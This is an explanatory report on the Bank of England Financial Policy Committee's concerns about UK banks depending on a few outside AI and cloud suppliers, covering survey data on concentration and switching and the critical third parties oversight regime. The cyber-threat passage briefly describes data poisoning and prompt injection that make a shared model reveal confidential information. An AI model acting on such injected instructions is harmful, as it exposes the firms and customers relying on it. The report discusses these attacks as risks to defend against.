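# The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee on banks' reliance on outside AI and cloud providers

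## What worries the Financial Policy Committee about outside AI and cloud providers?

Banks and insurers in the United Kingdom buy much of their technology from companies outside the financial sector. They rent computing power and storage over the internet (cloud computing), buy data, and increasingly buy artificial intelligence. Often the AI is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that customers can adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the most familiar kind. A company that supplies such a service to a regulated firm is called a third-party provider. If many firms depend on the same few providers, a failure at one can disrupt them all at once, which regulators call concentration risk.

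Two UK authorities supervise individual financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct and markets. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), a committee of the Bank, is responsible for the financial system as a whole. Parliament created it by amending the Bank of England Act, with effect from 1 April 2013. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), its main task is to identify and monitor systemic risks and to act to remove or reduce them. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. The Governor, the deputy governors and the chief executive of the FCA sit on the committee, and a Treasury official attends without a vote.

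In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (9 April 2025), a report on AI in the financial system, the FPC explains why a committee is needed when supervisors already check each firm. Firms may lack the information or incentive to consider how their choices affect others. For example, ten banks might each compare cloud companies and pick the same one because it is the most reliable. Each bank lowers its own chance of an outage, but outages that would have come on different days now come on the same day, so a customer who cannot pay from one account cannot pay from another either. Each bank has chosen sensibly, and none would gain by moving alone to a less reliable supplier.

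The Committee named four areas of concern in that report:

- banks' and insurers' use of AI in core financial decisions, such as lending and the pricing of insurance;
- the use of AI in financial markets, where trading models might lead many investors into the same positions;
- "Operational risks in relation to AI service providers", meaning that a failure at a supplier could interrupt vital services;
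- a changing cyber threat, since AI can help attackers as well as defenders.

Outside suppliers have a heading of their own in this list, but they also turn up under the other three.

### Models, computing power and data

Banks' most visible dependence is on the AI model. They generally buy the most powerful models from vendors, because only a very large business can justify the capital needed to develop one. Vendors often supply these models already trained, as a cloud service. Bank staff use them for tasks such as writing code and searching for information.

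Some firms build their own models. The Bank of England spoke to people in the markets where high-frequency traders and quantitative hedge funds operate, and found that these firms tend to develop their models in-house. A firm that does this doesn't need a model vendor, but it may still rent cloud computing to develop and run the model, and buy training data from aggregators, companies that gather large data sets from many places.

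A single company may also provide more than one of these layers. A bank that buys a language model through the cloud company that already hosts its records depends more on that company, even though it has added no new supplier. Banks also don't always fully understand what they have bought. About half of the respondents to the regulators' 2024 survey of AI use reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, which the Committee linked to the wide use of vendors' models. A bank that only partly understands its current model will struggle to tell whether a replacement does the same job.

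### How one failure reaches many firms

In its section on service providers, the Bank of England report discusses the risk of an outage. In the Committee's scenario, banks rely heavily on vendors' models for customer-facing functions, and one or more key models fail. If the banks cannot switch providers quickly, many of them lose the ability to deliver vital services, such as time-critical payments, at the same time. The Committee presented this as a possible future and did not claim that banks already ran their payments this way.

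A technical failure that stops payments can also cause financial problems. Liz Oakes, a member of the FPC, explained how in a May 2026 speech. When payment and settlement systems fail, a firm may be unable to post or receive collateral, or may miss a margin call (a demand to top up the security behind a trade). Other firms then go short of cash they were counting on. Customers and investors who lose confidence withdraw their money, leaving the firm with less to meet the next shock.

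As evidence of the risk, the Committee pointed to July 2024, when a flawed update from the cyber security firm CrowdStrike caused computer systems to fail around the world and interrupted important banking and payment services. The incident is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many firms at once. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the fault was in an update to security software, the interruptions were temporary, and the Committee cited no case in which the loss of an AI model had stopped a bank from making payments.

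A mistake shared by many lenders may stay hidden for years, unlike an outage, which is obvious. If many lenders build on the same open-source model component or data library, and it contains an unnoticed error, they all misjudge the same risk. They then charge the wrong price for it, lend to the wrong borrowers, and discover the losses at the same time. Large banks may respond by cutting their lending to everyone, or the losses may make people doubt other institutions too. The Committee compared this with the 2008 financial crisis, when collective mispricing of risk had helped to fuel a debt bubble. It listed this danger under core financial decisions and a version of it under financial markets, where traders who use the same few models or data sets could take similar positions and then all have to sell at once.

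The remaining route is a shared security weakness, which the Bank of England report covers under cyber threats. If systemically important firms all use the same flawed model, an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into the rest. The attacker might corrupt the model's training data (data poisoning) or give the finished model malicious instructions that make it reveal confidential information (prompt injection). The Committee pointed to recent ransomware attacks on financial firms and their suppliers, which had not affected financial stability but did show that disruption at one firm can cause disruption at others.

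The pages on service providers cover the outage but not the bad loans or the security flaw, which need different remedies. A spare supplier can get a bank through an outage if the bank can move its work across in time. It doesn't help a bank that has already made the bad loans, and it helps little against a security flaw if it relies on the same component.

### What the Committee proposed in 2025

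The FPC considered it uncertain whether the AI market would be limited to a few suppliers. The models are costly and complex, which favours large developers, and some companies are vertically integrated, owning several parts of the supply chain of hardware, computing services and models. But the Committee also noted the wide availability of open-source models, which a bank can run without depending on one vendor. It expected firms' exposure to third parties to keep growing as models became more complex and outsourcing became cheaper, but did not forecast how many suppliers would remain.

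Open-source models only partly address these worries, though. A bank that downloads one still needs computers to run it, and may well rent those from a cloud company. The Committee's own example of collective mispricing also starts with shared open-source components, which everyone can end up using even in a market with many sellers.

The Bank of England report recommends no new rule on AI vendors. The Committee relied on existing measures instead. Regulators require firms to keep important business services running through severe disruption, within limits that each firm sets, and the FPC has set its own limit for critical payments. A new regime, which grew out of a 2021 FPC finding, also lets the Treasury bring critical third parties, providers whose failure could threaten the financial system, under the regulators' oversight. The Committee wrote that some suppliers of data and AI models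 "could also emerge as potential future critical third parties" if the financial sector used them more, but it named no company and gave no threshold or date. It added that AI services might differ from other outside services because the most powerful models are so complex and because specialised, niche providers may be hard to identify.

The authorities and the industry were writing a "shared responsibility model" for AI, which is guidance on what the bank and the supplier are each responsible for when a bank uses a supplier's system. For example, it would cover which of them must manage the data in a given kind of deployment. This should help with failures that happen because each side thought the other was in charge, but it does not give banks more suppliers to choose from.

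Otherwise the plan was to watch. For service providers the Committee listed three kinds of information:

- the regulators' AI survey, for how much firms use third parties;
- market shares of the common AI suppliers;
- what supervisors learn from the firms they oversee.

The Committee said it might later add reports of AI-related incidents and stress tests of operational resilience based on threats that AI makes possible. It also admitted that AI's effects may not show up in the market data and measures of financial strength it normally uses, because AI works inside firms' internal processes.

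The Bank of England later told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the AI Consortium, a forum of public bodies and private companies, was working on concentration risks, "including from third-party model providers", and would report in 2026.

### From little evidence of systemic use to a more prominent threat

A year after the report, the FPC reviewed all four areas, assessing how large each risk was, where it was heading, and whether there was enough data to track it. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that the financial system had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. Firms were hardly using it for credit decisions, insurance underwriting or core trading. The Committee thought a key reason was the firms' own caution, since they judged that systems they could not interpret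 or predict carried more risk than gain in these tasks.

The Committee did not expect this to last. More firms intended to use advanced AI, and adoption could speed up sharply once better technology changed the costs and benefits for them. The Committee asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agentic AI (systems that act on their own towards a goal) in payments and financial markets. A firm might profit from deploying such agents while other people bore part of the cost, for instance through more payments fraud. The examples in the record all concern firms' use of AI rather than their suppliers, so the record is a better guide to the Committee's view of AI in lending and trading than to its view of dependence on vendors.

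By the end of June the Committee's tone had changed, more because the newest models had become much more capable than because of anything banks had done with them. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found that the latest frontier models (the most capable of their time), including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable systems with little human input. These were controlled tests without active defenders, and the Committee cautioned that success in them did not prove a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank. It still judged that frontier AI could pose material risks to UK financial stability.

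In July the FPC set out three scenarios in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), all of which involve shared suppliers. In the mildest, defenders use AI well and stay ahead of attackers, but they may rely on a handful of frontier AI companies to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The Committee called this a possible "new channel of concentration risk". This dependence differs from the one in the 2025 scenario, because a bank that uses no AI models in dealing with customers could still need an AI company to keep its ordinary systems safe.

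In the middle scenario, large firms defend themselves well, but problems reach them through shared dependencies. Attackers might break into a shared supplier, or the supplier might shut down its service as a precaution, and several institutions would lose the service at the same time. The Committee had in mind smaller suppliers, common software components and sectors such as telecoms. In the worst case, known but unrepaired weaknesses build up across firms and their suppliers, and a supplier may be unable to help all its affected clients at once.

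All three scenarios involve far more patching, which means repairing software flaws by installing updates. The Bank of England reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 423 bugs in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. It also reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company like CrowdStrike, had released an update in May 2026 that covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, when fewer than five a month was usual. Every patch changes a working system, and people make errors when they rush such changes. At its June meeting the Committee said that patching "could itself become a source of systemic operational risk". The CrowdStrike failure began with a faulty update, so it is a better example of this newer worry than of an AI model outage.

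In July, the FPC noted that open-weight models, whose core parameters anyone can download and run, may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months. It was concerned about attackers getting hold of them. The short gap also matters for concentration, because a bank could have a usable substitute when a vendor fails, if it has the computing power and has prepared for the change.

The Committee again relied on the existing regime and stressed the importance of "operationalising" the arrangements for critical third parties. But the Bank of England's record of the June meeting shows that the Committee also asked what resilience to expect of smaller technology providers, and whether firms might need shared infrastructure to recover from an attack. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, concluded from the July report that critical third party status "is not the boundary of what matters",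 since the Bank also expects resilience from other material technology suppliers.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on the 26th, goes further. The FPC wrote that the growing sophistication of AI agents and open-weight models was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat and adding to interconnections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". In 2025 the Committee had said that wider use of AI might add to these interconnections, and it now described this as happening. It also warned about the borrowing behind the AI boom, which ties lenders and investors to AI companies financially. This link is separate from reliance on technology companies' services, although a firm could have both links to the same large technology company.

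Despite its stronger language, the Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wanted safeguards to increase as firms give these agents more authority.

Most of what followed in November concerned exercises and tests. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes an industry-wide simulation in October of disruption at a global cloud provider, and an exercise set for December in which the financial authorities would practise responding to several frontier AI incidents at once. In 2027 the Bank's stress test of cyber and operational resilience will include a frontier AI scenario, much as the Committee had suggested in 2025. The October simulation directly addressed dependence on cloud providers. The 2027 scenario, in this account,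 covers sophisticated cyber incidents and related disruption, which is closer to the Committee's cyber concern than to the loss of a model that banks rely on. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA also opened a consultation on managing cyber risk, which runs until 26 February 2027. The draft guidance explains how current requirements on matters such as governance and third-party relationships apply to cyber security, and adds no new rules.

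## How concentrated is the supply, and could firms switch?

The FPC's main numbers on outside suppliers in its 2025 report came from the survey of AI use that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. The third edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms. The fourth, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. It received responses from 196 firms, and most of its figures come from the 105 that completed the full questionnaire.

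Firms report on themselves in both editions of the survey, and the respondents are not a representative sample of the sector. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, encouraged all firms to complete the latest survey before it closed on 31 July, but firms that already use AI were probably more likely to respond. In the 2024 edition, 75% of respondents used AI. In a government survey from early 2025, only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted it, according to the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), a report by two industry executives whom the government appointed as AI Champions for the sector. Estate agents and small firms may explain some of the gap. This bias matters less for the FPC than it would for a study of the whole sector, because trouble at a large bank threatens financial stability more than trouble at a small broker does.

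### How much AI firms buy in

Outside suppliers provided 17% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the outside share rose faster, from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. Firms base this rating on factors such as how many customers a system affects and what it could do to the firm's solvency.

According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons between editions. A few big users also heavily affect the totals. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of the total, while almost half of respondents had ten systems or fewer. If those ten firms had raised their bought-in share by 14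 percentage points and other firms' shares had not changed, the overall share would have risen by six points, as it has since 2024.

Operations and IT also grew from about 22% of reported systems to about 31%, and firms already bought 56% of their AI in that area in 2024. If the share bought within each area had stayed the same, this change in the mix of work alone would have raised the overall share bought from 33% to about 36%.

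The change among important systems is harder to dismiss. In 2024 firms rated 16% of their bought-in systems as highly material, the same proportion as for all systems. By 2026 the highly material share of all systems had fallen to about 7%, although the number of such systems had grown. If outside suppliers provide 39% of all systems and 53% of the highly material ones, a bought-in system is now nearly twice as likely as an in-house one to be highly material.

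The kinds of AI that firms use are also changing. In 2024 the most common was gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees to predict, say, whether a borrower will default. Foundation models made up 17% of systems. In 2026 generative AI, which produces text, code or images and usually runs on a foundation model, made up 56%. Foundation models and generative AI aren't exactly the same category, but the shift towards them is clear. It makes firms more reliant on vendors, because a bank can train a gradient boosting model on its own data but generally has to buy its language models.

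### What the top three's share measures

The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and compute relationships that firms reported in 2026, and 98% of respondents used at least one of the three. The 79% figure counts each relationship once, regardless of how much the firm spends or how important the service is, so a service that runs a bank's payments counts the same as one that stores its old training videos.

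In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three providers of cloud, of models and of data. They then calculated what share of the entries went to the three companies named most often. If ten banks each list three cloud providers, and 24 of the 30 entries name the same three companies, the top three's share is 80%. It would still be 80% if every bank did nearly all its work with just one of those companies, or if the banks also used dozens of small providers they didn't list.

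The 2024 share for cloud was 73%, somewhat lower than in 2022. The definitions have changed since then, so the rise from 73% to 79% is poor evidence that the market has become more concentrated, though both figures show that it was concentrated at the time.

The FPC is worried about how many firms a single failure would hit. The 98% figure is more useful for estimating that number, but it still allows a wide range. If each firm used only one of the three providers, and the providers had equal market shares, a failure at one would hit about a third of respondents. If most firms used all three, a failure at one would hit nearly all respondents, but each firm would have two other suppliers it already knew.

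Models and data looked less concentrated than cloud in 2024. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of model providers, up from 18% in 2022. For data providers, the top-three share rose from 25% to 33%. News reports of the 2026 survey gave a share only for cloud and computing, so this report relies on the 2024 figures for models and data. The model figure is probably out of date because firms have added so much generative AI since then.

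Counting direct suppliers can also miss dependence further down the chain. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) points out that different software companies may use the same underlying model or cloud. A bank that buys a customer service assistant from one company and a document search tool from another would list two suppliers, but if both products use the same model, an outage of that model could stop both from working.

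### Moving to another supplier

Concentration does less harm if firms can switch providers. At an event in July 2025, Tom Mutton, a Bank of England official, asked how far firms were "locked into those sorts of vendors" (Seers and Hersey, 2025, *Bank of England sounds warning over concentration in AI-related services*). The 2026 survey has a partial answer for cloud and computing.

Firms described 37% of 169 cloud and compute relationships, or about 63, as both highly critical and hard to replace. For 35% of those 63, or about 22, the firm had tested an exit plan for moving the service elsewhere or bringing it in-house. That leaves about 41 highly critical, hard-to-replace relationships, roughly a quarter of the 169, without a tested exit plan.

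These are relationships, so a firm with two of them counts twice. Some firms may have a written plan that they have never tested. The other 22 may not be safe either. A bank may have rehearsed an orderly move that takes several months at the end of a contract, but that is little help if the supplier fails hours before payments are due.

techUK (2026), a trade association for technology companies, explained in March why such moves are hard. Many firms set up their cloud systems with configuration code (infrastructure-as-code) or build on a supplier's proprietary designs, and their AI services depend on trained models and on the pipelines that feed them data. "Substitution in theory does not mean substitution in practice", it wrote. It suggested that firms look beyond the number of vendors and ask how deeply each one is built into their systems, and how long it would take to regain control.

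A new language model may respond differently to the same instructions, so a bank that switches models has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and get the result approved before using the new model with customers. A model can still look easier to replace than a cloud provider, since the bank sends text and gets text back.

Some people in the industry think a second cloud provider isn't worth the trouble. In The Stack's *Bank of England warns AI could exacerbate concentration risk*, chief information officers said regulators no longer saw "multicloud failover", the ability to switch to another company's cloud when the first fails, as essential. According to the article, the largest providers have mostly proved resilient, and failures of a whole region are very rare. On this view, a bank can protect itself well enough by spreading its work across several regions of one provider.

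An outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 is a useful test of that view. Two automated processes that maintained the network address of a database service in northern Virginia got out of step and left the address blank. Other Amazon services that relied on the database also failed, and full recovery took about fifteen hours. In the UK, the outage disrupted online services at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, three brands of one banking group. A bank that keeps its data in London can still depend on a service that runs from Virginia, sometimes through a supplier it has never dealt with directly.

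The service recovered within a day, which fits the view that large cloud companies fix faults quickly, and the outage did not threaten UK financial stability. The outage gives weaker support for relying on several regions of one provider, because those regions may share services that fail together. The fault was in ordinary cloud infrastructure, not an AI model, but an AI service running on the same cloud would be just as exposed to it.

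### What happens when everyone moves at once

The AI Consortium, which the Bank of England and the FCA set up in May 2025, has a workshop on concentration. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October 2025 list the workshop's main concerns, which include reliance on a few providers, disruption from model updates, limits on computing capacity, the need for minimum standards and a shortage of skilled people.

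Whether an exit plan works depends partly on how much spare capacity other suppliers have. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' concern that if a few companies hold most of the computing power and expertise, firms may be less able to respond when a widely used AI service fails. A bank might test its exit plan when no other bank is switching and find that a rival supplier has enough capacity. If fifty banks ask that rival for capacity at once, some may have to wait. The 22 tested plans in the survey could therefore offer less protection when a failure affects many firms than when it affects only one.

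By June the workshop had surveyed people in its members' professional network. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month, the results suggested that firms had few alternatives for models and computing power, and that they relied more on software as a service, which the supplier runs and the customer uses over the internet. This can make a supplier harder to replace than when the bank hosts the model itself.

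This is thin evidence, because the minutes give no sample size or percentages, and people surveyed by their own contacts may well share those contacts' views. The members include staff of banks, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and techUK, and they speak for themselves, not for their employers or the regulators.

### How well firms know what they buy

A firm needs to understand a system to replace it or to notice that it has gone wrong. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Wraight reported that 81% relied on vendor assurance (what the supplier tells them about its product) and contracts for third-party systems. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation after a failure, but it doesn't help the bank's staff find the fault.

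Supervisors expect banks to test and monitor the models they use, but 54% of respondents had difficulty applying those expectations to a vendor's model. The vendor may also change the model after the bank has tested it. Members of the AI Consortium said in February that suppliers often made changes at short notice and that firms had limited control over those changes.

A quarter of the 48 firms that answered a survey question on vendor updates accepted them automatically, though the sample is too small to show much about the sector. The practice still matters because an update can do harm without causing an outage. For example, if several banks use the same model to pick out suspicious payments, an update could make it miss a common type of fraud at every bank that installed it, while the service kept running. Testing each update first would reduce this risk but delay security fixes, which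 the FPC wants firms to install quickly.

Firms expect to become more concerned about their dependence on third parties. In 2026, 40% of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. The 63% figure reflects opinion about the future, but it is consistent with the 2024 survey, in which respondents expected this systemic risk to grow more than any other.

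### Control without ownership

The AI Champions wrote in the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* that UK banks can only stay competitive if they buy AI and cloud services from a few large international companies. They wanted the UK to develop more of its own AI through partnerships, without shutting out foreign suppliers.

techUK put more weight on the choice that already exists. In techUK's *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026), which it launched on 25 November, the association argues that firms need the capability to use technology well, control over it and a choice of supplier, all at a proportionate cost. They don't need to own the whole chain from data centre to model. According to Business Quarter, the accompanying recommendations include contract terms for what happens when a supplier withdraws a model, and system designs that let a bank change one component without replacing everything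 around it. techUK also wants banks to stop duplicating checks on suppliers, since smaller developers struggle with the cost of repeated assessments.

techUK has an interest in this argument. It represents technology companies, which gain if banks keep buying from them, and the database company MariaDB sponsored the launch. Some of its proposals could nevertheless cost established suppliers business, because they would make it easier for customers to leave.

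The argument is also stronger for a single bank than for the financial system. A bank with good contracts and flexible software can recover from the loss of a supplier even if it owns none of the technology. But easier switching doesn't stop banks from all choosing the same supplier, and if that supplier failed, they would still need a rival with enough spare capacity to serve them.

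## How does the critical third parties regime work?

Until 2023, UK regulators could make a bank manage its suppliers but had no direct power over them. They could require the bank to check a cloud company before signing a contract and to plan for the company's failure. If they wanted to know how the company tested its systems, they had to get the information through the bank. *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (Bank of England, 2024) explains that when many firms share a supplier, the danger to the financial system can be too large for any one firm to track or control.

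The critical third parties regime gives the regulators power over the supplier itself. The Treasury designates a supplier, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee its services that matter to the financial system.

### From the 2021 finding to working rules

The FPC began monitoring firms' shared dependence on suppliers in 2017 and looked specifically at cloud companies from 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could increase risks to financial stability "in the absence of greater direct regulatory oversight". The government set out its plans in 2022, and Parliament passed the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. On 29 August 2023 this Act added a new chapter, starting at section 312L, to the Financial Services and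 Markets Act 2000, the main UK law on financial regulation.

The regulators consulted on detailed rules from December 2023 to March 2024 and received 62 responses. Suppliers wanted to limit their compliance costs, while financial firms wanted suppliers to share more information and be more accountable, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The final rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Treasury made its first designations in July 2026, so the rules applied to no suppliers for their first eighteen months.

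### The test for designation

Under section 312L, the Treasury may designate a company that provides services to regulated firms (such as banks, insurers and payment companies) or to market infrastructure (such as clearing houses). It may do this only if it considers that a failure or disruption of those services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system".

This test is about the consequences of a failure, not its likelihood, so a very reliable company can meet it. A threat to confidence in the financial system is enough, even if no bank would lose much money. The Treasury can also consider a supplier's services together when none would be systemic alone.

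In forming its opinion, the Treasury must weigh two factors:

- how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the UK economy or to the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system;
- the number and type of financial firms that use the supplier.

The regulators usually recommend which suppliers the Treasury should designate as critical. They first look at how many firms use a supplier and how important those firms are. A supplier to five of the largest banks may therefore concern them more than a supplier to a hundred small brokers.

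Next, the regulators ask how and how quickly a disruption would spread through the financial system. A bank may rate a service as material because losing it would stop the bank lending for a day, but that alone does not make the service systemic. They also consider whether other suppliers have the capacity to take over, how hard it would be to switch, and whether the current supplier has direct access to firms' data or other assets.

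The regulators do not usually recommend a supplier for designation if a UK authority already supervises the resilience of the same services. They also leave out companies that serve only other firms in their own group, such as a bank's in-house technology subsidiary.

### From recommendation to designation

The Treasury generally expects the process to take about six months:

1. The regulators recommend a supplier and say which of its services could have a systemic effect. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
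2. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond in writing. The Treasury must consult the regulators and may consult others, such as government departments.
3. The Treasury weighs the evidence against the legal test, normally within another three months.
4. If it decides to designate, it tells the supplier which services it considers systemic, and makes regulations that name the supplier and set a start date. Parliament does not debate or approve them.

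Six months is short for legislation, but firms can adopt the technology in weeks, so a supplier could become systemically important well before the rules apply to it. The regulators try to reduce this delay by watching for suppliers that do not yet meet the test but might later. They also review existing designations and can recommend that the Treasury remove one.

The Treasury designates a legal entity rather than a whole corporate group or a single product. This matters because the large technology companies serve UK customers through subsidiaries, and the regulators can enforce their rules only against the designated entity. The regulators can, however, demand information from other companies in the group.

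### The nine designated providers

The Treasury made the first regulations on 8 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *HM Treasury adopted regulations designating 4 cloud service providers as critical third* (2026). They took effect on 13 July and named four companies, each part of a larger American group: the subsidiaries through which Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud serve Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Microsoft's Irish operating company, and Oracle's UK company.

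In a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the Treasury described them as the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes the letter.

On 17 November the Treasury announced five more, as reported by Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*:

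- BlackRock Financial Management, Inc.
- Bloomberg L.P.
- Bottomline Technologies Limited
- Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited
- Form3 UK Limited

This second group extended the regime from general cloud computing to specialised financial technology. BlackRock, best known as an asset manager, also provides other institutions with investment management technology through its Aladdin platform. Form3 provides payments technology and runs its services across several cloud companies. A bank that uses Form3 therefore depends on those cloud companies too, even if it has no contract with them.

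None of the nine mainly develops AI models. The law sets no maximum number, as HM Treasury noted in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, but the government expects the total to remain small.

### What a designated provider must do

Each of the three regulators has its own set of rules, with the same content. The version in the PRA Rulebook's *Critical Third Parties* section begins with six fundamental rules. A provider must act with integrity; use due skill, care and diligence; act prudently; have effective risk management; organise its affairs responsibly; and be open and cooperative with the regulators. The first five rules apply only to a provider's systemic services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system, while the sixth applies to all its services to financial firms.

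Eight more specific requirements follow:

1. Governance: the provider must appoint people to deal with the regulators and make clear which staff are responsible for what.
2. Risk management: it must identify and monitor risks to its systemic services, and learn from incidents and tests.
3. Supply chain: it must manage the risks from its own suppliers. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the essential ones cooperate and give the regulators relevant information.
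4. Technology and cyber security: it must take reasonable steps to make its technology resilient, and test its protections regularly.
5. Change management: it must assess, test and approve each change to a systemic service before making it.
6. Mapping: within 12 months of designation, it must document the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service, and how they depend on each other.
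7. Incident management: it must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service. Within 12 months it must also have a playbook, a set of plans for handling an incident and communicating with firms and regulators.
8. Termination: it must be ready to end a service in an orderly way, help transfer it to another supplier or back to the customer, and return the customer's data.

The change management rule addresses the kind of mistake behind the CrowdStrike failure, although CrowdStrike is not a designated provider. Mapping should help find hidden dependencies, such as a service in London that cannot run without a database in Virginia. The termination rule could make a bank's exit plan more realistic, but it doesn't create spare capacity at the supplier the bank wants to move to.

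A provider must regularly test whether it could keep each systemic service within its maximum tolerable disruption in severe but plausible scenarios. The provider sets that limit itself, so it can make the test easier to pass by setting a generous one. The regulators have said they will look closely at how providers choose their limits and scenarios, and may ask for extra tests. Each provider must also rehearse its playbook with a representative sample of its financial customers within 12 months of designation and at least every two years after that.

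A provider must submit an interim self-assessment within three months of designation and a fuller one every year. The first four providers' interim assessments were due in October 2026, and their mapping, playbook and first rehearsal are due by July 2027. The regulators accept that a provider may not be able to show full compliance in its interim assessment. Financial firms do not receive the interim assessment, but a provider must give firms that use its systemic services its test results, disruption limits and an edited version of each annual assessment.

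The regulators review each provider every year to agree on the main risks and plan their work for the next 12 months. They then write to the provider, setting out their concerns and the action they expect.

### Powers, sanctions and fines

Under the Act, each regulator can make rules for designated providers, demand information and direct a provider to do something or stop doing it. It can also commission a report from an outside expert (a "skilled person"), appoint investigators and, with a warrant, enter premises. It must consult the other two regulators before using its powers. A provider can challenge a direction or a sanction before a tribunal.

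If a provider breaks the rules, a regulator can publish a statement saying so. It can also ban the provider from serving financial firms, ban firms from using its services, or attach conditions to them. It can limit a ban to certain services or to new contracts.

The sanctions in this part of the Act do not include fines. The Act's right to sue for damages over certain rule breaches also does not apply here, so a bank that loses money in an outage would normally have to rely on its contract with the provider.

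A full ban would be hard to use. Before imposing one, the regulator must be satisfied that it will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system, but the Treasury designated the provider because losing its services could do that. A ban on new contracts, or a condition that the provider fix a weakness by a certain date, is easier to justify. Public criticism may also hurt a provider whose customers care about reliability, but the regulators have had little time to test how well this works.

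### A cloud outage, step by step

Suppose a designated cloud provider's database service fails at 9am on a Monday, and several banks can no longer process payments. The service is systemic, and the provider has set its maximum tolerable disruption at two hours.

The provider must treat the outage as a reportable incident by 11am. It may have to do so earlier, because its own assessment of the incident and the need for urgent action also count under the regulators' joint guidance for providers, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024). If its engineers can see at 9.30am that the outage will almost certainly exceed the limit, they should warn the regulators then. An attack that exposes banks' data can also be a reportable incident, even if the service keeps running.

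The provider then sends reports to both the regulators and the affected firms:

| Report | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | As soon as practicable after the incident occurs | What has failed and where, the cause if known, action so far, expected recovery time |
| Intermediate | As soon as practicable after a significant change, such as finding the cause or restoring the service | New information about the incident and the steps taken to resolve it |
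| Final | Within a reasonable time of resolution, normally 30 working days | Root causes, repairs and their timetable, chance of a repeat, lessons for the provider and its customers |

The initial report has no fixed deadline in hours. The guidance advises the provider to put speed before detail, but people could still disagree about what was practicable while engineers were trying to restore the service.

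The provider must also give the regulators the names of the affected firms and of any other authorities it has told. This helps the regulators see how far the outage has spread, which they would otherwise work out from separate reports by banks. Each bank uses the provider's report to judge whether it can keep its payments within its own limits. The bank must still carry out its own contingency plans and report to the regulators itself.

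The regulators assess how serious the incident is and may share information with the Treasury, foreign regulators or, for a cyber attack, the National Cyber Security Centre. If it could cause major disruption, they may invoke the Authorities' Response Framework, under which the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury coordinate their response.

The regulators can also ask the provider for updates at set times, and order it to supply them if necessary. They could order other action too, such as shutting down a faulty service that the provider wants to keep running for its other customers, if they think a shutdown would be safer. If they do this to protect financial stability, those customers can't claim damages from the provider for obeying in good faith. A direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers this necessary.

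After the service returns, the regulators can require repairs, order an early rehearsal of the playbook or commission an expert report. An outage does not in itself prove a breach, but if the regulators suspect that the provider broke a rule, for example by making an untested change, they can investigate and impose the sanctions described above.

The rules apply wherever the provider carries out the service. A fault in Virginia like the one that caused the October 2025 Amazon outage would therefore fall under them if it seriously disrupted a systemic service to UK firms.

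### What designation does not mean

Designation is different from authorisation, the permission a bank needs to do business, as the regulators noted in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Designation is not an endorsement either. A provider may say that the Treasury has designated it, but must not suggest that the regulators approve of it or that its services are therefore better than a rival's.

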